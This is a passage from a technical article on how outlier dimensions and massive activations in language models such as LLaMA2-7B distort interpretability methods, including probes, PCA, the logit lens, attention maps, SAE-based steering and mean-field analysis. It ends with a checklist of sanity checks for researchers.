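Rudman and colleagues found that fine-tuning can make an outlier dimension encode the label, so a probe that uses an outlier isn't always wrong. The effect of outliers on probes that read SAE features is less clear. Delisle and Tan trained probes on 20 SAE features for four text classification tasks, and removing the first component before SAE training changed the average accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model. However, *Size Doesn't Matter* attributes the better probing results of its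 cosine-scored SAEs to their weaker response to vector length. These findings can both be true, because removing one direction doesn't make all vectors equally long.

### Principal component analysis

Researchers often plot the first two principal components to see how a model arranges its inputs. One token per text can be enough to determine the first component. Suppose that LLaMA2-7B has its two massive activations only at the first token of each 4,096-token text, that those two dimensions are near zero at every other token, and that the other dimensions have a standard deviation of 0.3. The massive activations then account for about 86% of the variance. In 128-token texts, they account for more than 99%. The plot would show one distant point for each text's first token and a dense clump of all the other tokens.

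Results can therefore depend on the length of the texts. Delisle and Tan measured the first component's share in layer 6 of Pythia-160M and found that it was 88% with chunks of 128 tokens, 67% with 512, and 33% with 2,049. A study that compares how many dimensions two models use should give both models texts of the same length.

Removing more components than necessary doesn't reliably help. In an SAE test on Pythia-160M, removing one component raised the share of matching top-50 features from 4% to 86%, while removing 2 to 50 components gave 74% to 90%.

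### Reading earlier layers through the output matrix

A language model normally applies its final normalisation and output matrix only after the last layer. Researchers can also apply them to an earlier hidden representation to see which words the model seems to rank highest at that point. This method is often called the logit lens.

Massive activations distort the reading because almost nothing else survives the final normalisation. At the first token of LLaMA2-7B, the score of each possible next word t would be almost entirely:

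55.1 · gₐ · wₜₐ + 32.5 · g_b · wₜ_b

Here 55.1 and 32.5 are the normalised massive activations from the earlier example, a and b are their dimensions, g holds the weights of the final normalisation, and w is the output matrix. This sum depends little on the text, so the method would list nearly the same words for any input. The words would also mean little, because the last layers normally cancel the massive activations before the model uses this matrix.

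At ordinary tokens, an outlier dimension can make a model look less certain than it is. If the outlier accounts for 90% of the squared magnitude, normalisation shrinks the other coordinates to about 32% of the size they would have without it. Suppose one word's logit would otherwise be 6 higher than another's, making the word about 400 times as likely. With the outlier, the difference falls to 1.9, and the word is less than 7 times as likely. If the outlier then disappears in a later layer, the model appears to become more certain there, although the other coordinates haven't changed.

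This illustration assumes that the outlier adds about the same amount to both words' scores. An outlier with uneven output weights could also favour particular words. A researcher can separate the two effects by repeating the reading with the outlier fixed at its usual value in the last layer.

### Attention maps

An attention map shows how much weight each token gives to earlier ones. Attention sinks, such as the first token or a full stop, dominate many of these maps. Sinks usually have short value vectors, so a reader who looks only at the weights can easily overestimate how much they matter for the prediction. Multiplying each weight by the length of the matching value vector gives a better estimate of how much each token contributes.

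Some researchers delete the sink from the map and rescale the remaining weights to sum to one. This makes the other tokens easier to see, but it hides how active the head is. Suppose one head gives 95% of its attention to the sink and 4% to a name, while another gives 20% to the sink and 64% to the name. After deletion, the name has 80% in both maps, although its original weight was 16 times as large in the second head. The sink's share should therefore appear beside the rescaled map.

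Strong attention to a token also doesn't prove that the token has massive activations. In Llama-3.2-3B, Adler and colleagues found that tokens at clause and sentence boundaries received 1.4 to 1.7 times as much attention per occurrence as content words. But the typical magnitude in the massive dimensions was about the same, 0.71 for boundary tokens and 0.73 for content words.

### Steering vectors

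Steering adds a vector to the hidden representation while the model runs, to push its output towards a topic or behaviour. Researchers often set the length of this steering vector as a fraction of the hidden representation's length. At the first token in LLaMA2-7B, the hidden representation has a length of about 3,044, so a steering vector set to 10% of that has a length of about 304. The 4,094 ordinary coordinates taken together have a length of 12.8, so the steering vector is about 24 times as long.

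The push would completely overwrite whatever the ordinary coordinates held, but cosine similarity with the original vector would stay at about 0.995 if the push is at right angles to it. The attention sink would probably survive, because the massive activations still dominate after normalisation.

Using the average length for all tokens creates a different error. In a 128-token text where every other vector has a length of 12.8, the first token raises the average to about 36. A push of 10% of the average is then 28% of an ordinary token's length. Using the median length instead avoids this.

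#### When the steering vector contains the outlier

Outliers can also enter the steering vector itself, which is often the difference between the average hidden representations of two sets of prompts, such as polite and rude ones. Suppose the prompts have 25 tokens in one set and 30 in the other, and the averages include the first token. In LLaMA2-7B, the massive activations alone then create a difference of length 20, because averaging over more tokens dilutes them more. If the ordinary coordinates differ by 0.1 each, their combined difference has a length of 6.4. About 91% of the steering vector's squared length would then reflect prompt length instead of politeness.

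Delisle and Tan tested how outliers affect steering with SAE features. They chose five of the 50 most important features and changed their values to make a model switch between "is" and "are" when the subject of a sentence changed. They counted the switch as a success only if the model did not also respond when a different noun changed. The table shows average success over three SAE training runs.

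| Model | Original ranking | Ranking without features near the first component | First component removed before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4.2% | 2.0% |

The original ranking was useless for this task in all three models. The corrections helped, but success remained rare in GPT-2 and Qwen, so outliers were only part of the difficulty. In Gemma-2-2B, where the first component is less dominant, every method succeeded 64% to 65% of the time.

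### Fixing outliers at their usual values

Researchers can correct an analysis by holding outlier dimensions at their average values instead of deleting them. Adler and colleagues tested this in their 2026 study of attention. They replaced each head's attention with its average over a large body of text, so that each weight depended only on the two vocabulary entries involved. Starting from the embeddings, they used this "mean field" and the model's own feed-forward blocks to predict, layer by layer, the average representation of each of the 1,000 most frequent tokens.

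Outlier dimensions can ruin such a prediction through normalisation. If the predicted outlier is 10% too large and dominates the vector, every other coordinate becomes about 9% too small in the next block's input. The group therefore reset the outlier dimensions to their measured averages during the calculation. The table shows the cosine similarity, after centring, between the predicted and real representations in the last layer.

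| Model | Without the correction | Outliers fixed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Qwen-3-14B | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.60 | 0.58 |

The correction helped three models but not the two Llama models, which also have outlier dimensions. In Llama-3.2-3B, most of the error came from an early feed-forward block that multiplied the incoming error by 17. The largest massive dimension accounted for only 1.2% of the error. An analysis of a model with outliers can therefore fail for other reasons.

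The correction also narrowed the gap between two methods. In Qwen-3-14B, the mean field had an average similarity of 0.82 over all layers, while an alternative based on how often words occur together had 0.26. Correcting the outliers raised the alternative to 0.50 and left the mean field almost unchanged at 0.83. The mean field was still better, but outliers had caused a large part of the original gap. The correction also raised the mean field's relative error in Qwen from 0.64 to 0.72, even though its direction improved slightly.

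### Checks before trusting a result

Training a model without outliers would avoid many of these problems, but researchers usually have to study a model as its developers released it. The following checks take little compute compared with training an SAE or running a large steering experiment.

1. Plot the values of every dimension and the length of every token's vector before starting. Look for a separate cluster of large values, as in Bird-MAE, and find out which dimensions and tokens produce it.
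2. Before training an SAE, compute γ after LayerNorm and count the dead features at the random starting point. If γ is high, start the bias at the geometric median. If many features are still dead, try whitening.
3. Compare an SAE's score with that of a trivial reconstruction that copies only the few largest coordinates or the first principal component. Report the error outside that component, and report ordinary tokens separately from very long ones.
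4. Train the SAE at least twice from different starting points before interpreting its most important features. A feature that appears only once may be part of an arbitrary way of building the outlier.
5. Train a probe with and without standardisation. If the accuracy or the chosen dimensions change a lot, report both versions.
6. For principal components, repeat the analysis without very long vectors and with texts of another length.
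7. When reading attention maps, record each sink's weight and the length of its value vector. When reading earlier layers through the output matrix, check whether very different texts produce the same list of words.
8. For steering, set the strength from the median length of ordinary tokens and leave sink tokens unchanged. Check how much of the steering vector's squared length lies in outlier dimensions, and use prompts of equal length to build it.
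9. Repeat the main analysis with the outlier dimensions fixed at their averages, using separate averages for sink tokens. If the result changes, find out what the outliers contribute before giving the result a meaning.
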